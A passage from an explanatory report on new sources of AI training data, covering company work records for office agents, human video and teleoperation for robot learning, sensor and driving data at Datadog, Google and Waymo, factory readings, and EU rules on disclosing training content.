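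Outsiders cannot tell how much of such a gain came from work data. A developer may change the pre-training text, the training method, the expert-made tasks and the amount of reasoning between models, and the leading companies do not publish how much each change contributed. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model in the same release, equalled GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, an improvement that could also have several causes.

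The best-known collections cannot be a major cause of the scores that Kan and colleagues published on 2 November. The court approved the sale of Spirit's records to Google only on 17 November, so those records cannot have contributed, and Meta's recordings cover only about two months. Unreported purchases could have contributed.

### Whether the gains would last

Buyers of archives are betting that a model can learn a skill at one company and use it at another. This is plausible for the login repair, since many companies have similar faults, but less so for one office's habits, such as who has to approve a refund. Jackson and colleagues plan to tailor Composer to individual organisations because coding habits differ between them. In the NVIDIA experiment, the set of recordings that covered the widest range of program combinations did better than other sets of the same size. If that also holds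 for companies, a thousand small archives from different trades would be more useful than one very large archive from an airline.

Developers can also get some of the expected gain without training. In a 2023 experiment, Oded Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft found that letting a model look up passages helped it answer questions about recent events far more than training it on the same passages did. Looking things up is cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million input tokens, reading 20,000 tokens of company policy costs 16 cents, or less than one cent at the lower price for text the model has recently processed.

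Letting a model read company documents is a better way to supply facts, such as a refund limit, than training it on them. Training should work better for judgement, such as knowing when a request is odd enough to ask about, because no document spells that out. A test of work data should give the same documents to the model trained on that data and to the one that wasn't. Otherwise the measured benefit of training would include gains that a search program could have provided.

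Competitors without the data may also catch up. Cursor has more records of how programmers respond to its tool than any rival. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 model scored 63.2 per cent on the company's own benchmark, just behind the 64.8 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Composer 2.5 was much cheaper, averaging $0.44 per task on a separate coding index, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Anthropic trains on some of its own users' coding sessions, so the comparison is not between a company with work data and one without. The results suggest that such data can help a smaller developer produce a cheap model of similar quality, a smaller benefit than a lasting lead.

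### The missing comparison

A useful experiment would start with four identical copies of a strong model. One would get no further training. Of the other three, one would train on generated tasks, one on expert-made tasks and one on tasks built from real company records, with the same amount of money spent on each. The developer would then test all four copies on work from companies that supplied none of the data, with and without access to those companies' documents.

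Small gains would take a large test to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks each copy must attempt is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share of tasks that the model completes and d is the difference the developer hopes to detect. This gives about an 80 per cent chance of noticing a difference that really exists. For a model that completes half the tasks, detecting a 10-point gain takes 400 tasks and detecting a 5-point gain takes 1,600. OSWorld has 369 tasks and GDPx has 206. Giving every copy the same tasks, and running each task several times, would lower the number needed.

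Writing 1,600 new test tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $320,000 and $3.2 million, much less than Google bid for Spirit's records. The leading developers can easily afford such a test and may well have run one. They have little reason to publish the results, because good ones would encourage rivals to bid for the same archives.

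## Experiments with video and robot data from homes and factories

An office agent works through software, which can log every click. A robot that packs boxes or folds laundry has to control arms and fingers, and hardly anybody recorded such movements in detail before robotics companies began paying for the recordings. Because robot developers started with so little data, their experiments show more clearly how much each extra hour of recording helps.

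### What ordinary video leaves out

A training example for a robot is usually a recording of somebody doing a task (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). The model learns to predict the next movement, for example as a set of joint angles, from the camera images and the robot's position at one moment. This is the same behavioural cloning method used with clicks.

Software can estimate a hand's position from a cookery video on the web, but the video does not show how hard the fingers pressed. 彭 (2026), in *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a robot learning to lift an egg without crushing it. On video, a grip that lifts the egg and one that crushes it look almost the same until the shell breaks.

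Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of first-person video of daily life, has no measurements of the hands. To collect such measurements, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the 829 hours of video in *EgoDex* with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracked every finger joint while people did 194 tabletop tasks, including tying shoelaces and folding laundry.

The web can still supply raw footage. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video, about 41,000 of them from the internet. They described each moment with eight numbers per hand. Three give the wrist's position, four its orientation and one how far the hand is open. Where a source tracked the fingertips, they calculated the last number as

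openness = (d − d<sub>closed</sub>) ÷ (d<sub>open</sub> − d<sub>closed</sub>)

where d is the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger. If a hand counts as closed at 2 centimetres and open at 10, a gap of 6 centimetres scores 0.5. The score is the same whether the fingers are squeezing an egg or hovering on either side of it.

Ma and colleagues started with 104,000 hours of video and dropped more than half. They cut parts where the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped or the person barely moved.

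### Four ways of recording people

In teleoperation, a person uses controls to steer a real robot through a task. The recording contains the robot's joint positions and camera images, so it suits that robot exactly. But the operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching. Generalist, an American robotics company, says that delays and poor visibility also make teleoperated movements slower and less fluid.

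A hand-held gripper lets people record movements for a robot without using one. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a gripper that a person uses in place of their fingers. It records images, its own path and how far it is open, and a robot with a similar gripper can repeat the movements. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues note in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that carrying such a device makes it hard to work naturally. A person holding the gripper can also reach positions that a robot's arm cannot.

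A wrist camera leaves the hand free and films it close up, which helps when a head camera would miss the contact. Kareer and colleagues, most of whom work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, tested whether this footage improved what a robot learned from people. The footage helped with tidying a dresser and clearing a table, but not with tidying a spice rack or sorting eggs.

A head camera gets in the wearer's way least, but its footage is the furthest from what a robot needs. It shows five-fingered hands, while many robots have a two-fingered gripper. In *EgoScale*, a study led by NVIDIA, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) converted 21 tracked points on each human hand into the joint angles of a robot hand with 22 independent movements. When they kept only the wrist's path, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

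Companies rarely publish what an hour of usable data costs, but a guessed wage of $20 an hour gives a rough estimate. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a low-cost teleoperation station costs about $20,000, which comes to $40 a day over 500 working days. With wages, an eight-hour shift would cost about $200. A manager at a technology company told 彭 that a shift often yields only one usable hour, which would then cost the full $200. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has said that eight hours of this work yields eight hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*), which would bring the cost to $25 an hour.

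| Method | What it records | Cost per usable hour (at the guessed wage) | Mismatch with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | the robot's joints and camera images | $25 to $200 | none for the same robot, but slow movements |
| Hand-held gripper | the gripper's path, opening and close-up images | at least $20, plus the device | small for a similar gripper |
| Wrist camera | the wrist's path and close-up images | at least $20, plus the device | human fingers, no force |
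| Head camera | the wearer's view, with estimated hand positions | about $40 if half the footage is usable | human fingers, no force, hands sometimes out of view |

By this estimate, head-camera footage is not always cheaper than teleoperation if people are paid only to film. It is much cheaper when workers record it during jobs their employer already pays for, or when it comes from the web.

### Error and success as hours increase

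Zheng and colleagues pre-trained copies of a model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. They then trained each copy on teleoperated demonstrations of five tasks, including rolling up a shirt, sorting cards and drawing liquid into a syringe. They used 20 demonstrations for the shirt task and 100 for each of the others. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

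The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily as well. Zheng and colleagues fitted it with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

and defined D as the number of hours. At 20,000 hours, however, the formula would then give a negative error, which is impossible. It gives sensible values if D counts thousands of hours, with an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

On this reading, each doubling of the footage lowers the error by about 0.002. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much new footage. The line would reach zero error at about 3 million hours, so it must flatten before then. Because the published constants are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 18 million hours.

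Other teams have found the same pattern. *Motus2* (2026) reports a steady fall in error from 2,000 to 20,000 hours of footage from paired cameras. Open-HumanWAM's researchers cite Dyna-2, a project that extended the trend in predicting robot movements to a million hours. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings, for which the company fitted a slightly different rule:

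L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub>/D)<sup>α</sup>

Here D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D<sub>c</sub> and α are constants for each task. Under this rule, each doubling of D cuts the error by the same percentage, so the error never reaches zero. Generalist also found that a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 billion and 7 billion kept improving.

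Success on real tasks has risen less regularly than the error has fallen. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a well-controlled test that increased the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps, while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps the same. The success rate over four real tasks rose with each increase. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) reports a less regular result from three tasks with 20 attempts at each.

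| How the video was labelled | No human video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hand motion | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| DreamDojo's learned codes | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| LAPT-Scale's learned codes | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

In the last two rows, software learned a compact code for what changes between video frames instead of estimating where the hand was. With estimated hand motion, the robot did no better after 5,000 hours of video than after none. The whole drop after 3,000 hours came from one task involving a cup, where success fell from 100 to 40 per cent. With twenty attempts, chance can easily shift the result by 20 points, but a fall of 60 is too large to be chance alone. Additional footage may therefore not help if its labels are poor.

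In Open-HumanWAM's experiments, which used 100 to 50,000 hours of footage, success rates rose faster when the added footage covered new tasks and places than when it showed more of the same ones. In conditions unlike those of the robot demonstrations, each doubling of the footage added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

The same team tested real robots on four tasks after changing the tablecloth and the lighting. A model without egocentric pre-training succeeded in 2.5 per cent of attempts, while one pre-trained on all 50,000 hours succeeded in 67.5 per cent. Both had trained on robot demonstrations.

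### Whether human recordings are enough

Kareer and colleagues found that human video helped only when a model had already learned from a wide range of robot data. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks, each involving something the robot's own training lacked, such as an unfamiliar home or the idea of sorting eggs by colour. They then trained a model further on a mix of these recordings and robot data. Success at tidying a spice rack rose from 32 to 71 per cent, and the share of eggs sorted correctly rose from 57 to 78 per cent.

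The gains disappeared when the researchers started from a model with no robot pre-training, or with only a quarter of the usual variety. The human recordings were about as useful as new recordings from the target robot for the eggs and the dresser, but the robot recordings worked much better for clearing a table.

This seems to conflict with the NVIDIA study, in which the model trained on human video first and still benefited. The amount of video may explain the difference, since the NVIDIA team used 20,000 hours and the other team used 14. A few hours may help only a model that can already relate hands to grippers, while thousands of hours can teach much of what hands do. Even in the NVIDIA study, the robot could not learn a new task from a single robot demonstration without a small matched set, in which people and robots did similar tasks in front of the same cameras. With that set, about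 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings, the robot scored 0.88 out of 1 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing bottles.

HumanScale pre-trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data. It then trained both copies on 1,500 robot demonstrations and measured how well they predicted a robot's movements. On tasks that neither copy had practised, more human video kept lowering the error, while more robot data soon stopped helping. The researchers attribute this to repetition in the robot recordings, which come from fixed workstations and scripted tasks.

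The paper's abstract also gives success rates on real robots that are 52.5 per cent higher on familiar tasks and 90 per cent higher on unfamiliar ones, and presents them as gains over robot data. But the introduction describes the real-robot trials as a comparison with a model that had no such pre-training, so the advantage over robot data on real tasks is less certain than the abstract suggests. The researchers had also picked their human video for its variety, which may explain the result as much as the difference between human and robot data does.

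Robot data still helps when developers add it to a large amount of human video. In Open-HumanWAM's simulated tests, a model pre-trained only on human video completed 68.9 per cent of tasks in altered scenes, and one pre-trained on both human video and robot data completed 84.6 per cent. The second model also received pictures of the desired result, which may account for part of the difference. Without further training, however, robots failed most attempts at real tasks, even with both kinds of data. Across 20 such tasks, pre-training on 14,600 hours of robot data gave a success rate of 20.0 per cent, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised it to 30.5 per cent.

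For narrow tasks, developers may need to collect only human recordings. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that its HumanEgo system learned four tasks, each from 30 minutes of human demonstrations, and succeeded in 92.5 per cent of attempts. It did 41 per cent better than a system trained on the same duration of teleoperation. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a similar test with precise hand-held grippers and no teleoperated data in post-training, though the model may have used robot data earlier in its training. According to *HIL-UMI* (2026), a later paper, this approach can come close to the performance of teleoperation.

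Generalist has the strongest published results from training on large-scale recordings of people. It pre-trained GEN-1, released in April 2026, on half a million hours of recordings of people at work, without any robot data, and then used about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
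| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The extra recordings alone do not explain the gap between GEN-0 and GEN-1, because Generalist also used more computing, reinforcement learning and a new way of running the model. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a summary of the release, workers make the recordings wearing "data hands", pincers that capture small movements as well as images. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99 per cent reliability.

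Generalist's latest model needs even less robot data. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August, reports an average success rate of 59 per cent on ten tasks after the model had seen one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no training on the task. Ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations raised this to 83 per cent. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or a zip.

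### Collection by the million hours

Chinese companies now collect this material in large volumes. Maniformer, a subsidiary of the robot maker AgiBot, has gathered a million hours of data without using robots, according to 彭. Nearly 500,000 hours show bare hands filmed by head-worn devices, 350,000 come from wrist cameras and nearly 150,000 from grippers. The retailer JD.com has opened a collection community in Suqian, where people wear head-mounted devices at home and at work. The company aims to collect more than 10 million hours within two years. Reaching 10 million would take 2,500 people filming full time if every recorded hour were usable, or 5,000 if half were.

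HumanScale lists a public collection of factory video called Egocentric-100K, which contains 100,405 hours filmed by 14,228 workers wearing head-mounted glasses. That averages about seven hours per worker, less than one shift, so the collection shows little of how anyone's work changes from day to day.

Gig workers film for Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up founded by former Meta researchers. They wear a camera weighing under 45 grams on the head, chest or wrist while they prepare food, stock shelves or repair equipment. Memories.ai says it collected more than a million hours of video in its first month of testing and aims for more than 10 million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). It also says that three of the top five AI laboratories are customers, but does not name them.

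Paying contributors $16 an hour for the first million hours would have used all of the $16 million the company has raised. It must pay much less, have customers who cover the cost, or count footage that it did not pay for by the hour. If each contributor filmed 40 hours in the month, a million hours would have required 25,000 people.

Shao also describes Index, a platform where the robot maker Figure pays people to record everyday tasks. Such footage can capture coworkers and passers-by who never agreed to be filmed.

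### Staged rooms and real workplaces

Collection centres instead put robots and operators in rooms built to look like shops, bedrooms or factories. The centre at Shougang Park, a former steelworks in Beijing, opened in March 2025 with about a hundred robots and ten settings, including a car-assembly line. It aimed to trade more than a million data records a year. 彭 reports that the centre has stopped operating and that its partner, the robot maker RealMan, has withdrawn. The centre's operator says it is refitting the site for work on three-dimensional scene capture and world models, which predict how a scene will change.

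A centre can also fail because of rent, wages or a lack of customers, so the closure does not prove that staged data is useless. The manager who gave 彭 the figure of one usable hour per shift blamed high running costs as well as poor data. He also argued that a staged room lacks the changing sunlight and passing people of a real one, so a robot trained there would cope less well elsewhere. In Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, similarly said that such facilities lack the complexity of working factories and shops.

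Experiments support this argument only indirectly. The gains from HumanScale's robot data levelled off and Open-HumanWAM's more varied footage helped more, but neither team compared staged and real recordings of the same tasks. Generalist says that quality and variety matter more than volume. It compared models pre-trained on eight collections from different suppliers, some limited to set tasks and some free-form, and the models' prediction errors differed by less than 5 per cent.

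Staged rooms also let staff repeat a task, correct mistakes and measure movements precisely. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which runs such a facility, told Yicai Global that it processes each day's recordings overnight and delivers them the next day. It has supplied nearly 30,000 hours to outside customers and aims to build a million-hour collection. Reaching that total would take about 27 years if each of its 150 robots produced one usable hour per shift on 250 days a year, or a little over three years at eight usable hours per shift.

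A robot also needs some skill before a business will use it. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, told Yicai Global that robots should reach 70 out of 100 before they start real work, and can then learn enough to reach 90 or more. His company's parcel-handling robots were inaccurate on their first day and improved as they collected data on the job. On this view, staged recordings are useful for preparing a robot for work, and recordings from the job are useful for improving it after that.

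### Whether the shortage has eased

Yao Maoqing, Maniformer's chairman, told Yicai that the data bottleneck has eased and that data collection is now self-reinforcing. Generalist went further in 2025, saying that robotics was no longer limited by data. At the time, it was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week. Both companies own large collections and gain if customers believe the problem is solved.

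By contrast, Oana Jinga, a co-founder of Dexory, told Fortune that robotics lags far behind chatbots because the industry does not have enough data. Dexory's robots scan warehouse shelves and the company sells the resulting data, so she has a commercial interest in data being scarce. 彭 also reports that people in the industry generally think there is still too little data, several orders of magnitude less than language models had.

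Goldberg calls the difference a "100,000-year data gap", meaning the time a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. That is about 880 million hours, while Maniformer's collection has one million, or 114 years. The hours are not equivalent, because reading and handling objects teach different things, and nobody knows how many hours of handling a robot needs. Yao estimates more than 10 million, and perhaps more than 100 million, which would require the largest collections to grow at least tenfold.

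The two sides disagree partly because they mean different kinds of footage. Footage of people using their hands is no longer rare, and it will soon be plentiful if JD.com and Memories.ai meet their targets, but footage that accurately records movements and forces across a wide range of workplaces is still scarce. Maniformer says that its data covers touch and force as well as vision, but nearly half of its hours show bare hands, with no sensor to measure how hard they press. Rick Zhuang, who works on NVIDIA's models of the physical world, told Fortune that human video is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation. More head-camera footage could teach a robot where to put its fingers around an egg, but the robot would still have to learn how hard to squeeze from data recorded by a gripper or glove, or from its own attempts.

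## Experiments with readings from machines, vehicles and wearables

Force sensors, servers, cars and smartwatches produce lists of numbers in time order. Datadog, Google and Waymo have each published experiments with models trained on readings they collected themselves. Factories also have plenty of readings, but developers have found these much harder to use.

### From a temperature log to training examples

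Suppose a sensor on a pump records a bearing's temperature every ten minutes: 62, 64, 64, 64, 65, 65, 67, 69, 71, 71, 72 and 73 degrees. A developer first cuts the series into patches, short runs of readings that serve as tokens. At four readings per patch, this series has three.

The developer then scales the values, because a bearing at 65 degrees and a server handling a million requests a second would otherwise look like unrelated problems. A common method subtracts the average of the readings the model can see and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The first eight readings have an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 2, so

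scaled value = (reading − 65) ÷ 2

turns the first two patches into −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, 0, 1, 2. The model has to predict the third patch. If it predicts 2.5 for the first hidden reading, that converts back to 70 degrees. The sensor recorded 71, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

A model that predicts one patch (a block of consecutive readings) at a time must use its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead, so early mistakes carry forward. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Toto 2.0* by hiding up to 16 patches in a row and training the model to fill them all in at once. Each patch has 32 readings, so the longest gap is 512 readings.

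Their model also predicts a range instead of a single value. For each future reading it gives nine levels, from one that the reading should exceed nine times in ten to one that it should exceed one time in ten. For a level q with probability τ and an actual reading y, the penalty is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below it.

If the model sets its 90 per cent level at 72 degrees, a reading of 71 adds a penalty of 0.1 and a reading of 73 adds a penalty of 0.9. Over many examples, these penalties train the model to set the level where only a tenth of readings exceed it. The same forecast can reveal faults, since a reading far outside the predicted range suggests that something in the pump has changed.

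### Server readings at Datadog

Datadog, which sells software that monitors other companies' computer systems, trained its first Toto model on a mixture of its own server measurements, public time series and synthetic time series (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025, *This Time is Different*). For the second version, Khwaja and colleagues removed public data from pre-training. The three largest models trained on 5.04 trillion readings, of which 42.5 per cent came from Datadog's own systems and the rest were synthetic. Datadog used no customer data.

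The researchers ranked the models against other companies' forecasting models on several tests. On BOOM, a test built from Datadog's server measurements, the largest model had an average rank of 3.88 (lower is better), compared with 7.39 for a rival called Chronos-2. On GIFT-Eval, which covers fields such as energy, retail, weather and finance, its average rank was 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the best rival.

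The evidence that private readings are better than public ones is weak. Khwaja and colleagues tried many mixtures on a model with 10 million parameters, and the best one contained no public data. However, more than half of that mixture was synthetic, so the result can't be attributed to private measurements alone. They also did not repeat the search on their full-size models, the largest of which has 2.5 billion parameters. When they later trained the largest model further, the best mixture was 45 per cent public data. These results suggest that developers can leave public series out of pre-training, but they don't show that private series are better.

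The effect of adding more data is also unclear, because the larger models trained on more readings than the smaller ones. The two smallest models had stopped improving after 400,000 training steps, while the larger ones were still improving.

The results on unfamiliar data are stronger. The models led GIFT-Eval with no retail or weather series in their pre-training data, although the researchers had used part of that benchmark to choose the models' settings. The largest model also came first on TIME, a test made from 50 datasets that forecasting researchers had rarely used before.

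### Smartwatch readings at Google

*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a model pre-trained on readings from 5 million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. The watches reduce the output of five sensors to 34 signals a minute, such as heart rate and step count. During training, software hides some of these values and the model reconstructs them. The paper gives the total amount of data as more than a trillion minutes in one place and 2 billion hours (120 billion minutes) in another.

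The researchers tested SensorFM on 13,985 other people, with 35 tasks such as recognising high blood pressure or estimating the severity of depression. They left the model unchanged and trained a simple formula on its output for each task. On 34 of the 35 tasks, this beat models that used hand-designed summaries of the same readings.

SensorFM beat a tougher baseline, a model that used only demographic facts such as age and sex, on 24 of 30 tasks. On some of the others, such as predicting standard scores for heart disease risk, demographic facts have an advantage because doctors calculate the scores partly from them.

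Narayanswamy and colleagues increased the data from 5,000 people to 5 million and the model from 100,000 parameters to 100 million. Performance improved almost steadily with each tenfold increase in both, and had not levelled off at the largest size. Some versions of an earlier Google model, *SensorLM* (2025), showed diminishing returns beyond 12 million hours of data. The difference may be because Narayanswamy and colleagues enlarged the model along with the data.

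Google did not compare its private data with public data, and there may be no public collection large enough for a fair test. *LSM-2* (2025), a report on another Google model, mentions a public dataset that has only heart rate and step counts, while Google's own has 26 signals.

SensorFM worked on people outside its training data, but they wore the same brands of watch as the people in it. Narayanswamy and colleagues say it would probably need adapting for other devices. According to *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026), most evidence that these models improve with scale comes from identical hardware worn on the same part of the body, so a mixture of devices could give worse results.

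### Driving records at Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has tested how its models improve with more driving data. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model receives five seconds of positions and speeds, along with the road layout and traffic lights. It then predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, one small movement at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens.

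Prediction error fell as Waymo used more computing for training. With ten times the computing, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as large trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Models trained with more computing also failed fewer simulated drives. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

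The gains shrank towards the end of the range, however, and the researchers could not tell whether they were approaching the limit of how predictable traffic is. Another possible cause they suggest is repetition in the data. Each example lasts 16 seconds and starts 1.5 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring examples share about 90 per cent of their content. A separate driving study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that a model trained by imitation neared a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo had nearly 60 million clips, so where a plateau occurs probably depends on the model and the training method as well as the amount of data.

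To test whether a car can learn from the traffic around it, Waymo also trained models only on other road users' movements, then had them predict the Waymo car's own path. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's drivers. Observing traffic could be an inexpensive way to prepare for a new city, but Baniodeh and colleagues did not test cities missing from the training data. They also did not compare Waymo's records with public driving data.

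### Why factory readings are hard to use

Siemens, the German engineering company, argues that AI still falls short on technical drawings, 3D models and time series (Motion and Mechatronics, *Making AI Ready for Industry with an Industrial Foundation Model*, 2025). It is therefore building a model from 150 petabytes of engineering data (Automation World, *Siemens Bets Big on Industrial AI's Future with Altair Acquisition*, 2025). It has also agreed to exchange machine data with toolmakers including Grob, Trumpf and Heller (Siemens, 2025).

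Siemens does not appear to have published any test of the model. In October 2026 it said that new AI tools at its Erlangen factory had cut engineering effort by up to 85 per cent and costs by up to 20 per cent. These figures come from the seller, cover one factory and do not measure what the pooled data contributed.

*FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) is an open dataset that combines 113 million time steps from robot arms and a milling machine, about 70 per cent of them simulated. A motor that draws twice its usual current may be failing, or it may be lifting a heavy part as instructed. It is impossible to tell which from the readings alone, and most published factory logs leave out the instruction. Of seven earlier datasets that Petersen and colleagues reviewed, only two recorded both the commands sent to a machine and the effort its motors made.

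Collecting more signals does not always improve a model. In one experiment, a model learned to predict a robot's motor effort during normal operation, so that a large error would indicate a fault. Given 18 signals describing the commanded movement, the model scored 82.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Given all 124 signals, it scored 76.2. When it used the original 18 signals to predict measured torque (twisting force) instead, it scored 94.8. Someone therefore has to know what each column means before the data is useful.

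Manufacturers also name signals differently and make different ones available. Petersen and colleagues wrote conversion programs for more than 300 columns, and one KUKA robot did not report its joint speeds. A model trained to recognise the stages of a task on one real robot did much worse on a robot from another manufacturer.

Failures are the scarcest data. If 100 pumps each send a reading every ten seconds, they produce about 315 million readings a year. If each pump breaks down once every five years on average, a year's readings will include only about 20 breakdowns, probably with several different causes. To record more faults, Petersen and colleagues caused them on purpose, for example by loosening a fixture, in 72 per cent of their laboratory recordings. Their detectors could recognise the kinds of fault they had been trained on, but did little better than guessing on new kinds.

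### Simulated readings and small models

Developers can simulate data when real data is scarce, but this can make a model too narrow. In *IND-Eval*, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) at Cognite, an industrial software company, worked on forecasts for offshore oil wells. They trained one model on series from a general-purpose simulator, another on series from a version that imitated the slow oscillations seen in troubled wells, and a third on an equal mixture of the two. The table shows each model's error divided by the error of a simple forecast that repeats earlier values, so a score above 1 means the model did worse than that forecast.

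| Training data | Wells with severe slugging (surges of liquid) | Wells with unstable flow | General forecasting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General simulator | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| Oscillating simulator | 0.668 | 0.698 | 1.137 |
| Equal mixture | 0.639 | 0.677 | 0.826 |

Training on the specialised data alone improved the model's performance on wells but badly damaged its general ability, while training on the mixture kept most of the improvement and most of the general ability. Haugland and colleagues trained each model only once and had looked at data from the same wells when they designed the simulator, so the gains might be smaller on other wells.

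A factory may not need a large pre-trained model to monitor its equipment. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) compared one such model, MOMENT, with small models fitted to normal readings from the equipment being monitored. On 100 simulated jet engines, a small model scored 95.7 at picking out those close to failure, while MOMENT, which is about 10,000 times larger, scored 73.1. Large pre-trained models had the lowest error in forecasting electricity use in buildings, without any training on the buildings' meters.

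One likely reason is that the pre-trained models were not trained on data from machines wearing out. *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) examines the training data of five such models, including MOMENT. The datasets' documentation lists temperatures and pressures but no records of this type of machinery running or deteriorating.

Pre-training can still help if a developer also trains on some data from the machines. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) kept Chronos-2 unchanged and trained a small additional component to estimate how much longer two types of industrial device would last. This worked better than several models trained from scratch on the same real readings. Wen and Chen used MOMENT without such a component for their jet engines,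 which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

### Whether readings can replace text

Machine data has enough bytes to make up for any shortage of text, but file size is a poor guide to how much a model can learn. Siemens' 150 petabytes are more than 80 times the size of the indexed web's plain text, which is about 1.75 petabytes on Epoch's central figures, but engineering files are bulky. Toto's 5.04 trillion readings come to about 158 billion patches, the closest equivalent of tokens, or half a per cent of the number of tokens DeepSeek used for its larger model.

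Models also learn different things from these readings than from text. Datadog, Google and Waymo tested their models on forecasts, health measures and driving, and none of those tests measures whether a model reads, writes or reasons better in words. With the same amount of computing, Waymo's best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving may depend less on stored knowledge and more on spatial reasoning. If so, driving records would be a poor substitute for encyclopaedias and textbooks.

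Google has connected sensor readings to language in two ways. SensorLM learns from readings paired with written descriptions and can caption new readings, a useful but narrow skill. In the SensorFM study, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote health summaries for 31 people, and four clinicians preferred the summaries based on both SensorFM's predictions and the usual daily figures to those based on the daily figures alone. Gemini received the predictions as input and did not train on the readings, so its general command of language did not change.

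A direct test would be to train two copies of a language model on the same text and give one of them sensor readings as well. The developer would then compare their errors on new text and their scores on reasoning tests. A third copy should use the extra computing for a second pass through the text, since Chai and Xiong found that a second pass is nearly as useful as new text. Readings could count as a replacement for lost web pages only if they helped more than the second pass.

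## Audits of where the new data comes from and whom it represents

An outsider judging a training dataset needs to know its provenance, meaning where the data came from, who made it and on what terms a developer may use it. The European Union and California now require developers to publish part of this information, and researchers have started grading these disclosures.

### What European law requires

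The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used in pre-training and post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content supplied. They must list a private dataset bought from a third party only if it is already publicly known; otherwise, a general description is enough.

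The Commission asks for little detail about licensed content because the rightsholders signed the contract and know what they sold. That reasoning does not apply to employees whose company sells their emails without asking them. If Google used the Spirit archive to train a model offered in the EU, it would apparently have to list the archive, because the court made the sale public. Developers do not have to list Slack messages that a start-up sold them privately.

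The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will check whether developers have filled in the form properly, but not whether they trained on a particular work.

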